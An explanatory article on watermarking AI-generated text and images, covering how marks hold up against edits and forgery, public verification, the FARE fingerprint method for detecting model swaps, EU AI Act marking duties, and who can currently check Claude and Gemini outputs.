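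This replacement is exact only in the very artificial case of a model that chooses every bit by a fair coin flip. For such a model, the paper shows that marks based on ideal pseudorandom codes (error-correcting codes that look random without the key) are faithful. A real language model gives some words a higher probability than others, so parts of the code come out wrong. The detector has to tolerate these errors, so it also accepts some texts that have changed more than the ledger rule permits. The mark stays undetectable to users and survives the permitted edits, but the guarantee against false positives no longer holds.

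Marks in practical use are further from the ideal. Their usual guarantee covers only text written independently of the key, but someone who reads a chatbot's answers every day may reuse whole sentences from them. *Ideal Attribution* considers that guarantee too narrow when generated text is so common. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list and SynthID-Text also came without a ledger rule, so nobody can say exactly which edited texts their detectors should accept.

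Even a perfect ledger wouldn't settle the editor's question, because it could correctly show that the English wording of the Polish contributor's piece came from Claude, although the argument came from the contributor.

### Edited and forged marks

A mark like Claude's generally survives small edits and mixing with other writing, as long as enough marked words remain. Paraphrasing by another model weakens it considerably, and it doesn't survive translation by another system. Anthropic likewise expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. After Anthropic announced the mark, some critics called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others objected that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that these claims can't both be true, and that published research contradicts both.

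A claim that a watermark survives editing is meaningful only if it gives a passage length and a detection threshold. If editing halves the number of extra matches per token, a passage has to be four times as long to reach the same z-score, so a long report may still be detectable after edits that would hide the watermark in an email. OpenAI's detection figures for edited text are informative because they include a passage length and a target error rate.

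Most tests apply one kind of edit at a time. In practice, one program may summarise a text, another may translate the summary, and a person may paste the result into a report. Phan and colleagues want researchers to test such sequences and to measure how useful the text still is after each step. If an edit destroys both the mark and the meaning, the test provides little evidence that the mark is weak.

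A forged mark is more harmful to an innocent provider or user than a lost one. It makes text appear to come from a model that didn't write it, and the error can spread into moderation systems, audit logs and legal claims. A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it measures only accidental matches. In a serious case, an investigator relying on a hit should therefore look for other evidence, such as drafts, account records or the contributor's explanation.

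### Public verification

The detectors for the green list, the Gumbel rule and SynthID-Text use the same secret key as the software that adds the mark. If a provider published the key, anyone could check a text, but they could also imitate the mark or confirm that an edited text no longer carried it. Unlimited access to a detector creates some of the same risks even when the key stays secret. These risks are the main reasons to keep keys private and limit queries.

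Digital signatures offer a partial solution. The provider signs one block of a response with a private key and hides the signature in the next block. Anyone with the public key can read the signature and check it against the first block. *Ideal Attribution* proves that even a person with the public key can't produce a text that passes this check unless the provider generated its first block. An accused writer could then check a result without asking the provider, and a provider could make a much stronger claim that a rival had copied its outputs.

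But changing even one character of the signed block makes the signature invalid, so making the mark resistant to forgery removes most of its resistance to editing. The paper conjectures that cryptographers can build signatures that tolerate small changes, but leaves building them to future work. Nobody yet knows whether a mark can remain robust against an attacker who holds the detection key, though the existing pseudorandom codes provably can't.

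Providers could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which Phan and colleagues describe as a way to show that a detector ran correctly without revealing its key. Such a proof would stop a provider from misreporting a result, but the provider would still decide whose texts to test.

### When the provider is the suspect

So far we have assumed that the provider is honest and is looking for its own outputs. Suppose instead that a hospital buys access to an image generator that passed a safety audit, and the provider later switches to a cheaper one. The provider controls the key, so it can add the same mark to the cheaper generator's pictures. Yao and Juarez (2026) point out in *FARE* that the mark therefore shows only that somebody with control of the marking process added it, not which generator made the picture.

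Yao and Juarez check the pictures for a passive fingerprint instead. While the certified generator is still running, an auditor collects 100,000 of its pictures and trains a network to recognise the faint traces it leaves. The network divides each picture into square patches and gives every patch a score for how unlike the certified generator's work it looks. The score of the whole picture is the average of its k most suspicious patches:

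s(x) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

Suppose five patches score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The average of all five is 0.42, which hides the two suspicious patches, but the average of the top two is 0.85. The auditor then scores 10,000 more certified pictures and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of them exceed it. A false positive here is a certified picture that the auditor wrongly rejects.

In their tests, FARE detected swaps better than earlier methods that use the same information, including swaps between similar versions of one model. Detection from single pictures was weaker at false positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1 percent, but testing small batches recovered most of the loss. The method requires the provider to use the certified generator honestly while the auditor collects pictures. Under the strict contract that Yao and Juarez tested, even an undeclared change in compression counts as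 a violation. They don't claim that the fingerprint is impossible to forge.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as such. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, according to the law firm Cobalt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

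A voluntary code explains how to comply. The final text appeared on 10 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content*, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, though not all of them have promised to mark their outputs. The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 for the section on visible labels, with some organisations in both. The Commission explains that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

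The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and signatories must apply one to text longer than 200 tokens. Providers may also log outputs, which resembles keeping a limited ledger, but logging alone doesn't satisfy the code.

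Signatories must provide a free detector, though smaller providers may charge for very heavy use. They must also delete submitted content after checking it. A user can ask for a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a hash that identifies the exact content tested. This would let the editor prove later which version of the opinion piece the detector scored.

Plain text is an exception. Because its marks are less reliable, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts, including journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups, until better methods exist. This protects the public from misleading results, but an accused writer then has to rely on someone else who has access to the detector.

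The code requires providers to test their detectors on texts of different lengths and kinds, including content without their mark. It calls for low error rates but sets no numerical limit, so a hit from one compliant detector could be much more reliable than a hit from another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a common interface or a public signal that indicates which detector to use. An editor who suspects that a text is AI-generated but has no particular company in mind would then have fewer separate tests to run.

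### Who can check text today

Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, whether customers use them directly or through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to Europe.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Applications are open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. The newspaper editor may therefore qualify, but the contributor probably won't. A public tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only the credentials attached to files and doesn't check text.

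Google has marked text in the Gemini app since 2024, but its public checker doesn't accept text, as the agency Opace confirmed on 30 October 2026. OpenAI now plans to mark text under the EU rules. It held back its earlier text mark partly because, at its scale, even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong accusations. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test text for Claude's mark.

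### Can outsiders verify the marks?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure is the lack of independent checking, not watermarking itself. They sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters, and those who have looked found none, which is consistent with what Anthropic said. Other questions need Anthropic's cooperation. For example, outsiders would need access to the detector's scores to measure how often it flags human writing that Claude has edited. Only an outside audit could confirm that a provider uses one shared key for everyone, and no accredited body does such audits yet.

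The researchers propose five remedies:

- Providers release matched outputs with and without the mark, and a detector that returns a score.
- They disclose the mark's settings, including whether it stops when the model has little choice.
- Accredited auditors examine how providers manage keys and calibrate detectors, and people can dispute a result without depending on the provider alone.
- Everyone tests marks under a common protocol, with separate results for different languages and kinds of text.
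- Providers offer a common way to submit text to their detectors.

Some of this has begun to change since their paper appeared in September. Anthropic's preview lets approved researchers run the detector, and the EU's February deadline should lead to a common interface or something comparable. But Anthropic still controls access, and its public description of the detector gives no false positive rate or detection rate. Even if the editor learned that the detector had flagged the opinion piece, she couldn't calculate how often such flags are right.

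The need to keep the key secret doesn't justify withholding error rates. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a provider could also publish the mark's settings without revealing the key or making removal easier, because successful removal methods don't depend on those settings. There is a stronger case for restricting access to the detector, since unlimited queries help attackers. Giving auditors full access and the public a limited number of checks would reduce that risk and let people accused because of a positive result retest the text.
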